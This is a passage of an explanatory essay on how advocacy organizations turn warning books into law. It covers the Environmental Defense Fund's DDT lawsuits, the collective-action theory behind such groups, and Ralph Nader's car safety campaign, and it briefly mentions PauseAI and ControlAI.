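# Advocacy organizations as the link between risk books and laws, from the Environmental Defense Fund to PauseAI and ControlAI

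## Why might a warning book need an organization before it becomes law?

Advocacy organizations are permanent groups, with staff, money or members, that press governments for a policy. Many of the best-known American ones date from around 1970, and several were closely linked to a risk book. A risk book warns general readers of a danger and blames it on a product, an industry, a policy or a trend. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) attacked the careless use of pesticides, and in 1967 ten lawyers and scientists started the Environmental Defense Fund to fight DDT in court. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed car makers for road deaths, and Nader later founded several consumer groups. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass famine, and Zero Population Growth recruited among its readers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which began at the Massachusetts Institute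 of Technology (MIT) in 1969, was not inspired by a book. Two newer groups, PauseAI and ControlAI, both founded in 2023, want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all kinds of thinking. PauseAI's founder began worrying about this danger after reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

One explanation is that warning books lead to laws mainly through advocacy organizations. A book raises concern for a few months, but a law takes years, so someone must be paid to keep working on the issue until it passes. If that is right, the organization should usually exist before the law does, and it should have done something the law needed that nobody else was doing.

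The first half of the explanation, that concern fades fast, has reasonable support. *Success in books*, a statistical study of sales records, found that sales of recent nonfiction bestsellers peak within ten weeks of publication, and only 6% come after the first year. Sales are a rough measure of concern, since many people hear about a book without buying it. Anthony Downs, in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), described a similar rise and fall in public attention. Experts worry while hardly anyone else does. Then dramatic events alarm the public, which at first feels confident that society can fix the problem. People gradually learn how much a fix would require, often because the problem comes from something that benefits millions of them (Downs's example was smog and the car). They get discouraged or bored, another issue arises, and the old one gets little attention for a long time.

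Downs added that the institutions created at the height of the alarm "almost always persist", and gave as an example the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency that ran President Johnson's War on Poverty. That office lost its name in 1975, and Congress abolished its successor in 1981. But his general point held up fairly well when Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, checked it against 2,071 foundings, replacements and closures of US federal bodies between 1933 and 1982. Activity in most policy areas rose to a peak decade and then fell, but not all the way back. In the areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. They counted organizational changes, not results. Still, their finding suggests that a government agency, like an advocacy group, can be the body with salaries and a reason to persist.

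Laws take years on average, but some pass quickly. Congress passed a car safety law ten months after Nader's book came out. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *The (Sometimes Untraceable) Origins of Policy Ideas in Congress* reports that Jeremy Gelman, a political scientist, traced the ideas in seven landmark laws back to the bills where they first appeared. He found that ideas that linger in Congress usually do so for only a few years, though his sample leaves out ideas that never became law. The need for someone paid to keep pushing presumably grows with the length of the wait, and for some books the wait was very short.

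### The steps of follow-through

Follow-through is the route from a public warning to an enforced law: a bill, its passage, agency rules, enforcement, and defence against repeal. An organization can help at each step, though the steps require quite different work.

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, but anybody can write one, so a group with a lawyer on staff can hand a sympathetic member a finished draft. A committee may then hold hearings, at which the group's experts testify, and rewrite the text. Both chambers must pass the same version before it goes to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) notes that many bills skip the usual sequence. Gelman found that about 15% of the ideas in the seven laws entered at the very end, where nobody could trace the sponsor. This seems to favour whoever is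 still following the bill in its last week, though it is unclear whether lobbyists, staff or members supplied those passages. Recruiting also matters at this stage, because letters from the group's members show a politician that some voters care about the issue and will remember the vote.

A statute often leaves the details to an agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency issuing a binding regulation normally publishes a proposal, takes written comments and then publishes a final rule with its reasons. Industry usually comments, and a public interest group that employs a toxicologist or an engineer can respond in the same technical terms, which few readers of a book could do. Once the rule is final, somebody has to check whether the agency inspects, fines violators and meets its deadlines.

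An organization may also be needed to defend a law after it passes, because a law can remain intact and still do much less. The historian David Rosner, in the Milbank Memorial Fund's *Courting Disaster* (2015), recounts how the environmental and workplace laws of the 1970s stayed on the books after Ronald Reagan's election while the administration appointed agency heads who meant to shrink their agencies.

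A group can also skip the legislature and press an agency, by petition or lawsuit, to use powers it already has. A win produces an order or a regulation rather than a new statute, though it is easy to mistake for passing a law. Advocacy organizations are not the only ones who do these jobs, since Senate staff also write bills, reporters watch agencies, and university scientists testify.

### Why readers rarely organize themselves

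People who have read the same alarming book mostly don't form an organization on their own, even if there are a million of them. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not voluntarily work for a shared interest, even when they all agree on the goal and would all gain from it. Each person enjoys the result whether or not they helped, so each does best by leaving the work to others. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

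Suppose a safety law is worth 500 dollars to each of a million readers, and a donation of 20 dollars raises the chance of passage by one in a million. The donation is worth 500 dollars to the readers as a group, 25 times its cost, but only a twentieth of a cent to the donor. In general, a self-interested reader gives only if *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *p* is how much the gift raises the chance of success, which is tiny in a large group, *b* is the reader's own benefit and *c* is the cost.

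Olson described three ways a group can overcome the free-rider problem. The group may be small, somebody may compel people to contribute (as a union shop does), or the organization may offer contributors something that others cannot get. The American Farm Bureau Federation sold insurance that it normally restricted to members, and Olson noticed that it grew fastest when its policies were least popular with farmers. Its lobbying strength was a by-product of the insurance and other services. Readers of a risk book fit none of these cases well, because they are numerous, scattered and unknown to each other, and nobody can compel them to contribute.

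Olson's theory may apply less well to causes like clean air, since he conceded that it was "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies, which speak for people other than their own supporters. Assuming that donors buy a feeling of moral worth would rescue the theory, but Olson saw that this would also make it impossible to disprove. He noted in a footnote that if a group promises a utopia, even a minute share of an enormous benefit could make a contribution rational. The same reasoning applies to a catastrophe. If a reader values their own life at 10 million dollars, a one-in-a-million improvement in their odds of survival is worth 10 dollars, not far off the price of a membership. Olson doubted that this was the best way to think about utopian movements, and a reader would have to believe both the book and the one-in-a-million estimate. But the free-rider problem is probably somewhat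 weaker for books that warn of death for everyone than for books about unsafe car doors.

The record after 1965 fits Olson's theory poorly in any case. The political scientist Jack Walker surveyed American membership groups concerned with national policy in 1980 and 1981 and reported the results in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983). Half of the citizen groups, which were open to people of any occupation, had appeared since 1960, and in those twenty years they multiplied at twice the rate of groups based on occupations. The survey may overstate this growth, because it missed groups that had dissolved before 1980, and citizen groups probably dissolve sooner. Side benefits don't account for the growth. Only about 15% of the citizen groups offered members insurance, and commissions and services to individuals brought in roughly 1% of their revenue.

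### Founders and patrons

Political scientists have offered two main explanations of who starts such groups. Robert Salisbury's *An Exchange Theory of Interest Groups* (1969) compares a group's founder to someone starting a business. The founder puts in the early labour and capital, offers members benefits in return for dues, and keeps going as long as the dues cover the costs and some return. The benefits can be goods, company, or the satisfaction of standing up for a conviction. That satisfaction costs little to supply, but Salisbury thought members could easily give it up. On this account, the free-rider problem shrinks to finding one person willing to put in the early labour and capital. Sometimes that person is the book's author, as with Nader, but Carson died in 1964, three years before the Environmental Defense Fund was founded.

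Walker's answer was that citizen groups start with money from outside their membership. The survey went to 913 groups and 564 sent usable replies. Of the citizen groups, 89% had received outside help to start, compared with 34% of groups drawn from profit-making business. A trade association can begin with a few firms that already know each other, but a citizen group needs staff before it can find its members. Among citizen groups founded after 1945, 68% had start-up gifts from individuals and 39% had foundation grants, up from 17% with foundation grants in the earlier period. Citizen groups still depended on outside money in 1980, when dues, publications and conferences brought in 47% of their revenue, compared with 89% for the business groups.

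Patrons can also withdraw their funding. Students for a Democratic Society, the radical campus organization, had over 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966, but its main income came from United Auto Workers grants. When the union stopped paying, the central staff collapsed almost at once.

Nownes and Neeley (1996) replied directly to Walker's emphasis on patrons in *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization*. They surveyed founders and concluded that most public interest groups are started by independent founders, and a minority at a patron's request. The two findings are compatible, because a founder can have the idea alone and then look for funding, and Walker's 89% covers anyone who found it. Founders may also be inclined to remember the idea as their own. A companion article, *Toward an Explanation of Public Interest Group Formation and Proliferation* (1996),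 attributes the growth in groups to low start-up costs, spreading affluence and education, more active patrons and rapid social change.

*Resources and Agendas* (2021), a reassessment of Walker's work, may offer the most useful account for risk books. It finds that how a group gets started depends on whether it has an existing membership base or access to patrons. A bestseller doesn't supply a membership base, because the publisher keeps no list of the people who buy it. Someone has to collect readers' names and addresses. From the 1960s on, that usually meant direct mail, fundraising letters sent to large lists of likely supporters, and a group had to pay for the first mailing before it raised any money.

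Walker's survey also provides evidence against this explanation, since more than half of its 46 groups for the elderly formed after 1965, the year Congress passed Medicare and the Older Americans Act. Many groups in education, transport and environmental protection also formed after major laws. Walker concluded that in these cases the laws led to the groups rather than the other way around.

### Suing, lobbying and the tax code

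In the United States, the laws on lawsuits and taxes both influence how a founder chooses to use their money.

In a typical suit against an agency, the group asks a federal court to review something the agency did, such as approving a product, or failed to do. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges decide whether the agency's decision broke the law or was "arbitrary" or "capricious", not whether they would have chosen differently. This usually depends on whether the agency considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons. A group that wins seldom gets the policy it wants directly from the judge. The court cancels the decision, sends it back, or orders the agency to make one it has delayed, and the agency may then reach the same result with better reasons. The group still gains time and publicity, and the agency has to answer in writing.

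A group that sues must first show standing, the right to bring the case. The Supreme Court requires a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the challenged action caused and that a ruling could remedy, so standing is hardest to show for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Caring about an issue is not enough. *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972) concerned a ski resort planned beside Sequoia National Park. The Court accepted that spoiling a landscape can injure people who use it, but the club lost because it had not claimed that its own members went there. Members can therefore help a group sue as well as fund it, since one of them may have the injury the case requires. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court held that an organization cannot instead create standing by spending money to oppose a policy.

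Tax law mainly affects lobbying, which means asking lawmakers or officials to support or oppose a particular measure. Charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code pay no income tax, and their donors can deduct their gifts, but since 1934 Congress has forbidden them to make influencing legislation a "substantial part" of their activities. For decades it was unclear how much was substantial. In 1966 the Sierra Club ran newspaper advertisements against dams in the Grand Canyon, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) took away its donors' deduction, which gave any group that depended on large gifts reason to be cautious about lobbying.

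Lawsuits and comments on an agency's proposed regulation do not count as lobbying under this rule. A new group that wanted deductible gifts therefore had a good reason to hire litigators, although for a while it was uncertain whether groups that litigated would qualify. In October 1970 the IRS stopped ruling on applications from public interest law firms, then resumed a month later after protests.

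Congress made the limits clearer in 1976, when it let charities choose a test based on spending. A charity that spends 1 million dollars a year on its purposes may spend up to 175,000 of it on lobbying, and no more than a quarter of that on urging the public to contact legislators. The allowance is capped at 1 million dollars. Groups under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, but their donors get no deduction, so many organizations run one body of each kind. Since 1969 Congress has also taxed private foundations heavily on grants earmarked for lobbying. Many of Walker's citizen groups started on foundation money, so that rule alone must have steered a fair number of them towards research and the courts.

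### Triggers, groups and laws by date

| Book or other trigger | Group | First major federal law on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Silent Spring*, 1962 | Environmental Defense Fund, 1967 | Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act, 1972 |
| *Unsafe at Any Speed*, 1965 | Center for Auto Safety, 1970; Public Citizen, 1971 (both Nader groups) | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, 1966 |
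| *The Population Bomb*, 1968 | Zero Population Growth, 1968 | Family Planning Services and Population Research Act, 1970 |
| Protest at MIT over military research, 1968–69 | Union of Concerned Scientists, 1969 | Energy Reorganization Act, 1974 |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | PauseAI, 2023 | No ban on superintelligence by December 2026 |
| No single book | ControlAI, 2023 | No ban on superintelligence by December 2026 |

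## How did the Environmental Defense Fund use the courts to end most uses of DDT?

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) won court rulings that forced the federal government to review DDT under an existing law, and in 1972 the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancelled nearly all the insecticide's remaining uses. The group's link to *Silent Spring* was fairly loose, though people usually trace the campaign back to the book.

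Charles Wurster, the chemist who became the group's best-known scientific witness, had not read *Silent Spring* when he began studying DDT in April 1963, according to SEJ's *DDT Wars* (2015), a review of his memoir by the Society of Environmental Journalists. He was then at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire, and the town was spraying its elms with DDT against Dutch elm disease. He and his colleagues found no dead birds at first, but they collected 151 within a few weeks, according to Audubon's *The Real Story Behind the War Against DDT*. Robins were eating earthworms that had absorbed DDT. The town switched to another insecticide, but Wurster recalled in Environmental Defense Fund's *DDT wars and the birth of EDF* (2015), an interview, that stopping the spraying there had taken two years while hundreds of other towns continued. He had read *Silent Spring* by the time he moved to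 Long Island in 1965.

In 1957, before Carson wrote *Silent Spring*, the ornithologist Robert Cushman Murphy and other Long Island landowners sued to stop the federal government from spraying the area with DDT against gypsy moths. They lost, but Carson drew on the testimony for her book, so litigation and the book influenced each other.

Wurster joined a few Long Island scientists who met monthly in someone's living room. They suspected that spraying the marshes for mosquitoes was harming ospreys, whose numbers had fallen by 80 to 90%. He wrote a letter about this to a local newspaper, and a lawyer named Victor Yannacone phoned him the night it appeared. Yannacone was already suing the Suffolk County Mosquito Control Commission over a fish kill in a lake and wanted scientists to testify.

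After residents had spent ten years writing to editors and their congressman without effect, the Environmental Defense Fund's future founders went to court in 1966 to stop a county commission from using DDT. Within weeks a judge temporarily barred the commission from using it, and he kept the order in place for a year. The commission had brought no biologist to answer the scientists. The judge eventually dismissed the case. Wurster, one of the founders, recalled that the reason was a lack of standing, while Audubon's account is that the judge left the decision to county legislators. The commission never went back to DDT, and New York State banned it in 1970 or 1971 (the group's own accounts differ on the year). The Environmental Defense Fund's *Our story* says the court imposed a "ban" in 1966, which overstates a temporary order against one county commission.

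In September 1967 the scientists first asked the National Audubon Society, at its convention in Atlantic City, to take up the fight against DDT. Roland Clement, a vice president, was in favour, but other leaders were not. On October 6 the Long Island group incorporated on its own. This is fairly good evidence that the new organization was filling a gap, because an older one with members and money had turned down the same job.

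### Scientists, lawyers and money

The founders modeled the Environmental Defense Fund on the Legal Defense Fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organization, as Rosner noted in his article for the Milbank Memorial Fund. The Legal Defense Fund's lawyers brought cases for particular plaintiffs in the hope of changing the law for everyone, and in 1954 they persuaded the Supreme Court to declare segregated schools unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education*. The founders hoped to use lawsuits in the same way to protect the environment, and they chose a similar name.

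The Environmental Defense Fund's own addition was to make scientists equal partners in its lawsuits. The scientists chose the claims they could support, gathered the published papers, wrote affidavits and testified, while the lawyers looked for a law that would oblige someone to answer. In its prospectus from about 1970, held in Stony Brook University's *Environmental Defense Fund Archive*, the group argued that scientific knowledge influences policy far more as court testimony than in journals or advisory reports. A company or agency can ignore a journal article, but it may lose the case if it ignores a witness. The arrangement also imposed some discipline on the group. William Butler, one of its Washington lawyers, said in Time's *Sue the Bastards*, "We don't make a legal move unless scientists are sure of their ground."

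Yannacone sued on behalf of the whole American people and "generations yet unborn". He left in 1969, and EDF replaced him with two lawyers, Roderick Cameron and Edward Lee Rogers, who stopped trying to sue every polluter and picked cases that could set precedents. EDF still used quick suits where those worked. In June 1970 it and two other groups sued the chemical company Olin and the Army over DDT in a plant's wastewater, and Olin gave in three days later, as Wurster recounts in *Escalating the DDT Issue with More Court Cases* (2015).

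EDF had almost no funding at first. Wurster recalled that it had no office, staff, members or bylaws when it was incorporated. During its first big case, in Wisconsin, everyone except the chief counsel had a paid job elsewhere, and the coalition raised a little over $60,000. Like most citizen groups in Walker's survey, EDF had outside help to start. Its earliest patrons were arguably the universities and laboratories that kept paying its scientists while they testified. The National Audubon Society and the Ford Foundation also gave money in the early years. Formal membership began in 1970. Soon afterwards, Time reported that EDF had 25,000 supporters paying $10 a year, or about $250,000 in total, and a network of 60 lawyers and 700 scientists.

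The dues came after the group's first successes, and after it had filed the petition that led to the federal ban. Olson's theory can explain this reasonably well. The founders were about ten people who knew each other, and each could see that the work would stop without their own effort. Thousands of strangers joined once the organization had results to show them.

### The Wisconsin hearings

Wisconsin offered a better forum than Long Island because its law let citizens ask a state agency to rule on how a statute applied to a particular set of facts. The opportunity came up by accident. In October 1968 the Citizens Natural Resources Association, a local conservation group, acted with EDF's help to stop Milwaukee County from spraying its elms with DDT. The county agreed not to use it, leaving nothing to argue about. Moore recounts in *The Wisconsin Ban On DDT* that the state's hearing examiner,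 Maurice Van Susteren, was puzzled to see the winners looking dejected. He told them about the law on rulings, and on October 28 they asked the Department of Natural Resources to declare whether DDT was polluting the state's waters.

The hearing opened in Madison on December 2. Reporters expected it to last two weeks, but it lasted nearly six months. Moore blames much of the extra length on the pesticide industry's mistakes. Companies were used to congressional hearings, where hardly anyone contradicted their scientists, but in Madison the other side could cross-examine them. The industry's lawyer, Louis McLean, concentrated on discrediting witnesses personally. He questioned Wurster for three days and raised so many subjects that Wurster could put evidence on the record that the examiner would probably have excluded if Yannacone had offered it.

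The industry also argued that tests could not tell DDT residues from PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals that, like DDT, build up in animal fat. Its own witness, the chief chemist of a Shell subsidiary, conceded that a laboratory could separate them "with difficulty". The industry eventually replaced McLean with a more experienced trial lawyer.

Research on birds had also advanced since Carson's book, and Wurster described two of the main studies in his interview with the Environmental Defense Fund. A British scientist measured peregrine falcon eggs in museum collections and found that shell thickness had stayed constant from 1900 until 1947, when it suddenly fell by 18%. DDT had come into use worldwide in 1946. This was only a correlation, but the Patuxent Wildlife Research Center in Maryland then fed one group of captive kestrels, which are small falcons, the amount of DDT found in the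 wild and gave another group clean food. Within one generation, the first group's eggshells were 15% thinner. Studies like these gave the lawyers evidence that DDT caused the thinning.

According to Wisconsin's conservation hall of fame (WCHF, 2022), the examiner, Van Susteren, ruled in May 1970 that DDT was polluting state waters. *Judgment on Petition to Review* (Maloney, 1971) records that the department issued its formal ruling that October and that an industry task force challenged it in a state court, where EDF filed a brief defending it. But the state legislature had already voted to ban DDT in 1969 (Berry, *DDT battle 40 years ago is worth remembering*). As on Long Island, testimony and publicity seem to have had more effect than any judgment.

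EDF worked with local people, who had the grievance and the right to petition. Six members of the local association signed the original petition. Madison residents housed and fed the witnesses, and students and professors looked up references for them overnight. EDF brought a lawyer who could run a trial and scientists from several states, whom the local association would have struggled to find.

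### Forcing a federal review

State bans could not stop farmers elsewhere from using DDT, and most of what Americans still used went on cotton in the South. The main target was therefore the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947, which barred companies from selling a pesticide across state lines without a federal registration. The Department of Agriculture ran the registration system. Large (1973), in *The Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1972*, explains that Congress had designed it mainly to give farmers a product that worked and a label that told them how to use it.

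A 1964 amendment, passed three years before EDF was founded, gave the Secretary of Agriculture two ways to take an unsafe product off the market. He could issue a notice of cancellation, but the manufacturer could then ask for a scientific committee and a public hearing and keep selling until those proceedings ended. Or he could suspend the registration immediately if the product was an "imminent hazard to the public".

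On October 31, 1969, EDF, the Sierra Club, the National Audubon Society and a Michigan group petitioned the Secretary of Agriculture to cancel and suspend the registration of every product containing DDT. In November the Secretary issued cancellation notices for four uses (on shade trees, on tobacco, around the home and in water) and announced that he intended to cancel the other inessential uses. He didn't respond to the request for suspension. Environmental Law Reporter's *Toward a Noisier Spring* (1974) describes all four uses as insignificant. The department had, however, been cancelling minor uses since 1967.

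EDF thought the department was stalling. In February 1970 Wurster wrote to scientists on behalf of the Environmental Defense Fund (1970), asking them to send the department comments because the lawsuit might fail. He predicted that officials would take decades to "phase out" DDT, and that they would end "all but essential uses" while counting every use as essential.

The petitioners took the case to the federal appeals court in Washington, which made its first ruling on May 28, 1970. Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Hardin* (1970) summarizes the two points the groups won. The government had argued that only manufacturers and applicants could challenge a registration decision. Chief Judge David Bazelon replied that the statute allowed review for "any person who will be adversely affected", and that people who take in DDT from their surroundings qualified. An association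 could represent them, so the groups had standing.

The government had also argued that there was nothing to review, because the Secretary had not refused anything. Bazelon answered that failing to act on a request for emergency protection has the same effect as refusing it. The court sent the case back to the Secretary for a decision with reasons, but did not order any restriction on DDT.

In June the Secretary explained why he still refused to suspend DDT, and his explanation turned out to be very useful to the other side. He found that DDT caused cancer in test animals at large doses, that its effect on people at small doses was unknown, and that it was toxic to certain birds, bees and fish. He concluded that its use should continue to shrink in an orderly way while his department studied which uses were essential.

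In January 1971, Bazelon (1971) held in *Environmental Defense Fund, Incorporated et al., Petitioners, v. William D. Ruckelshaus* that these findings obliged the government to issue the notices. Congress had changed the law in 1964 to make manufacturers prove their products safe, and a cancellation notice starts the public hearing where they do so. If the Secretary could wait until he was certain of the danger, hearings would come "too seldom and too late". A "substantial question" about safety was therefore enough to require a notice, and the Secretary had just admitted there was one. The court ordered notices for every remaining use of DDT.

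EDF did less well on suspension. Bazelon deferred to the government's estimate of how likely DDT was to do harm, and asked only for a better explanation of the standard for suspension. Judge Roger Robb dissented from the whole decision, writing that the court was "undertaking to manage the Department of Agriculture" in a matter that Congress had left to the Secretary.

### The hearing and the 1972 order

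The EPA took over pesticide registration from the Department of Agriculture in December 1970, so its first Administrator, William Ruckelshaus, became the defendant in EDF's case over the department's decision. He issued the cancellation notices but declined to suspend DDT. EDF went back to court, and the judges told him to reconsider, but he came to the same conclusion. DDT therefore stayed on sale for most uses throughout the hearing.

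The hearing took seven months. It involved 125 witnesses and 365 exhibits and produced more than 9,000 pages of transcript, according to the footnotes to the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection* (1973). In April 1972 the examiner, Edmund Sweeney (1972), sided with the manufacturers and recommended that the agency withdraw all the cancellation notices.

His recommendation did not bind Ruckelshaus, who reviewed the case himself and overruled him. On June 14, 1972 he cancelled nearly all remaining registrations. EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) lists the exceptions as public health, quarantine, a few minor crops and exports. Ruckelshaus delayed the order until the end of the year so that farmers could learn to use substitutes. Environmental Law Reporter's *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use* (1973) reports that the agency cancelled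 the last farm uses in April 1973.

The manufacturers appealed to have the order overturned, and EDF appealed because it still let governments use DDT for public health. In December 1973 the appeals court rejected both appeals and upheld the order "in all respects", according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1973). One environmentalist said that no citizens' group had ever before permanently stopped a harmful nationwide activity and had an appeals court affirm the result.

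The DDT ban was a regulation, and Congress never voted on it. The final ruling came eleven years after *Silent Spring*. The legal power that Ruckelshaus used had existed for the last nine of those years, but someone still had to get an agency to use it.

EDF deserves only part of the credit. American use of DDT had already fallen from a peak of nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971. The EPA attributed the fall to resistant insects, better substitutes, public concern and government restrictions that began in 1969. The Agriculture Department also wanted use to keep shrinking, and the EPA, which replaced it as the pesticide regulator, was more sympathetic to environmentalists. Butler himself told senators in 1972 that no agency before the EPA had been so concerned about pesticides.

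Even the EPA fought EDF in court over suspending DDT, arguing that judges could not review its refusal. Nobody else had forced the government to put every use of DDT through a public hearing. From this evidence, I think the suits brought the end of DDT forward by some years, but probably not by decades.

The group then used the same method against the related insecticides aldrin and dieldrin, and got the suspension it had failed to get for DDT. The EPA halted their manufacture and sale in October 1974, in an order that Judge Harold Leventhal described in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc., and National Audubon Society, Petitioners*.

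### The pesticide law of October 1972

Four months after the DDT order, Congress passed the Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act, which rewrote the 1947 pesticide law. EDF influenced the act mostly through its lawsuits.

President Nixon proposed the bill in February 1971, a month after the court ordered the cancellation notices. Large argued that the court battle over DDT and similar pesticides had by then made new legislation necessary, because both environmentalists and manufacturers found the judges' handling of the old law too unpredictable. Ruckelshaus similarly told senators that the courts were taking the initiative in correcting the law's deficiencies, and that it would be unfortunate if they ended up deciding such delicate questions.

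The suits gave the pesticide industry a reason to accept a new statute by making the old one uncomfortable. The National Agricultural Chemicals Association, which represented 130 companies, supported the bill, though "not without substantial misgivings". But Congress had other reasons to act. A House committee had criticized the Department of Agriculture's enforcement in 1969, before any of the DDT rulings, and courts had found that the old law gave the government no good way to deal with people who ignored the label.

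Much of the new act dealt with that last problem. It banned using a pesticide in ways the label did not allow, and restricted the more dangerous uses to trained applicators and people working under them. It also extended federal control to pesticides sold within a single state. EDF's suits had little to do with these parts. The suits more clearly influenced the sections on cancellation and review, where Congress wrote into the statute that outsiders could challenge a refusal to cancel or suspend, and that the agency should weigh a pesticide's risks to people and the environment against its benefits.

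EDF also tried to change the text of the pesticide bill directly, with less success. Butler testified on June 15, 1972, the day after the DDT order. His testimony is in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1971* (1972). The House had already passed the bill, and the Senate's agriculture committee had approved its own version. Butler asked for about twenty changes, several of which Senators Philip Hart and Gaylord Nelson had already proposed as amendments. The Sierra Club, the National Audubon Society, the National Wildlife Federation and Nader's Health Research Group testified alongside him.

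Butler lost on some of the points he cared about most. He wanted appeals courts to keep hearing every challenge, since they had been quick in the DDT case, but Congress sent challenges to the slower district courts if the EPA had issued a refusal without a hearing. He wanted to delete a clause that stopped the EPA from rejecting a pesticide merely because nobody needed it, but Congress kept it. He also wanted citizens to be able to sue violators, as they could under the Clean Air Act, but the final act didn't allow this. When Hart asked whether the amended bill would have ended DDT sooner, Butler said it probably would have, but that this was speculation.

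The case for EDF's influence on the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let the EPA regulate industrial chemicals in general, is much weaker. Rosner lists the act among the victories he credits to both court challenges and growing environmental awareness, but he doesn't give EDF a specific role in it. The Nixon administration proposed such a law in 1971, and Butler cited the bill in 1972 as a model for citizen suits, four years before Congress enacted it. EDF's contribution is easier to see in the law's enforcement. In 1980 it persuaded the appeals court in Washington to strike down parts of the EPA's rules on PCBs, which the act required the agency to phase out.

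### Are courts a poor place to settle scientific questions?

Robb objected that judges were taking over a decision that belonged to officials. Others worry that courtrooms handle science badly, because lawyers pick witnesses who will help them win and the outcome can depend on who asks the better questions.

The DDT campaign gives this worry some support. Much of Wurster's evidence got into the Wisconsin record because the opposing lawyer blundered. Joseph Hickey, a wildlife ecologist who testified against DDT, remembered that Yannacone always had "one eye on the headlines". In his 1970 letter, Wurster cautioned scientists against sending comments that were "hedged, qualified, or 'gray'", although careful scientists often write that way. He may have been right that officials would use any qualification as an excuse for delay, but his advice was still about how to win.

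Rosner replies that courts might not be the "ideal" place to shape policy, but that they make competing experts face each other at a time when industry has great influence over legislatures and agencies. The Wisconsin hearing supports his view to some extent, since the industry's own chemist made the concession about PCBs.

In the federal case, the judges never decided whether DDT was dangerous. Bazelon wrote that his court had "neither an evidentiary record, nor the scientific expertise" to second-guess the government's estimate of the harm. He ordered a hearing, and the EPA weighed the science there. Anyone who thinks the result was wrong therefore has more reason to complain about the agency, where Ruckelshaus overruled the examiner who had heard the witnesses. The appeals court's approval doesn't settle which of them was right, because under the "substantial evidence" test judges ask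 whether a reasonable person could have reached the decision on that record, and two reasonable people can reach opposite decisions.

A campaign against a single chemical can also neglect what replaces it. Hart asked Butler about this at the Senate hearing, because some substitutes for DDT were far more poisonous to farm workers. Butler answered that cotton growers already mixed DDT with one of these substitutes, methyl parathion, so dropping the DDT would leave the danger about the same. He expected farmers to use less insecticide in the long run but admitted they might use more of the substitutes at first.

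The birds have since recovered much as the scientists predicted. By 2015 the lower 48 states had about 25 times as many bald eagles as in 1970, and peregrines, ospreys and brown pelicans had rebounded too. Other protections helped, including the Endangered Species Act of 1973, but the timing fits the eggshell research well. The recovery is not evidence about whether DDT causes cancer in people, a risk the Secretary of Agriculture had called unknown at small doses.

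## What did Ralph Nader's organizations add after the 1966 car safety law?

Ralph Nader founded his organizations after Congress passed the car safety law in September 1966, so they cannot be the reason it passed. This order is the opposite of the DDT campaign's. Much of his groups' work was pressing federal agencies to use powers that Congress had already given them.

### How the law passed without an organization

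Nader took up car safety in the 1950s as a student at Harvard Law School. He thought a car's design often decided whether people survived a crash, while the car industry blamed injuries on "the nut behind the wheel". He made the case in an April 1959 magazine article, "The Safe Car You Can't Buy". Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an assistant secretary of labor who had also written about road deaths, hired him in 1964 as a part-time consultant at $50 a day, according to The Pop History Dig, a history website.

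The Senate also took up traffic safety before the book appeared. In March 1965 Abraham Ribicoff, a Democrat from Connecticut, opened a long series of hearings on the federal government's role. His staff noticed how much Nader knew and recruited him as an unpaid adviser. Nader left the Labor Department that May to finish *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which came out on November 30. He argued that car makers knew how to prevent many deaths and injuries but cared more about styling. In the first chapter he attacked General Motors (GM) over the Corvair, a compact car whose rear suspension could make it skid and roll over.

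The book sold modestly at first. Nader later recalled that the New York Times had covered it on the front page, but The Pop History Dig places the article on page 68. President Johnson called for a highway safety law in January 1966, though few members of the public were following the issue.

GM then turned it into a national scandal. The company was facing more than 100 lawsuits over the Corvair and hired private detectives to find out whether Nader was involved in them. The detectives contacted almost 60 of his friends and relatives, pretended to be vetting him for a job, and asked about his personal life. The Washington Post reported on February 13, 1966 that someone was following him, and GM admitted the investigation on March 9. On March 22 its president, James Roche, apologized to Nader before Ribicoff's subcommittee and the television cameras. Nader appeared on all three network news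 programmes that evening, and the book became a bestseller.

Nader used the attention to push for a strong law. In January 1966 he had persuaded a friend, the attorney general of Iowa, to hold hearings on car safety, where the manufacturers opposed state regulation. Bollier's *Citizen Action and Other Big Ideas*, a history published by one of Nader's own organizations, explains that this made it hard for them to tell the Senate that safety was a matter for the states. Nader also insisted that the first federal standards build on those the government already applied to the cars it bought, which were the most advanced available. The Yale historian Paul Sabin gives him much of the credit for making the law stricter than the Johnson administration's original bill. Johnson signed it on September 9, along with a companion law on highway safety.

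Several people therefore did what an advocacy organization might have done. Ribicoff's staff ran the hearings, Senator Warren Magnuson pushed the bill, reporters kept covering the story, and Nader, who had no members or employees, worked full time as what the Post called a "one-man lobby for the public". Conditions were unusually good, however, because the bill's most powerful opponent had just disgraced itself.

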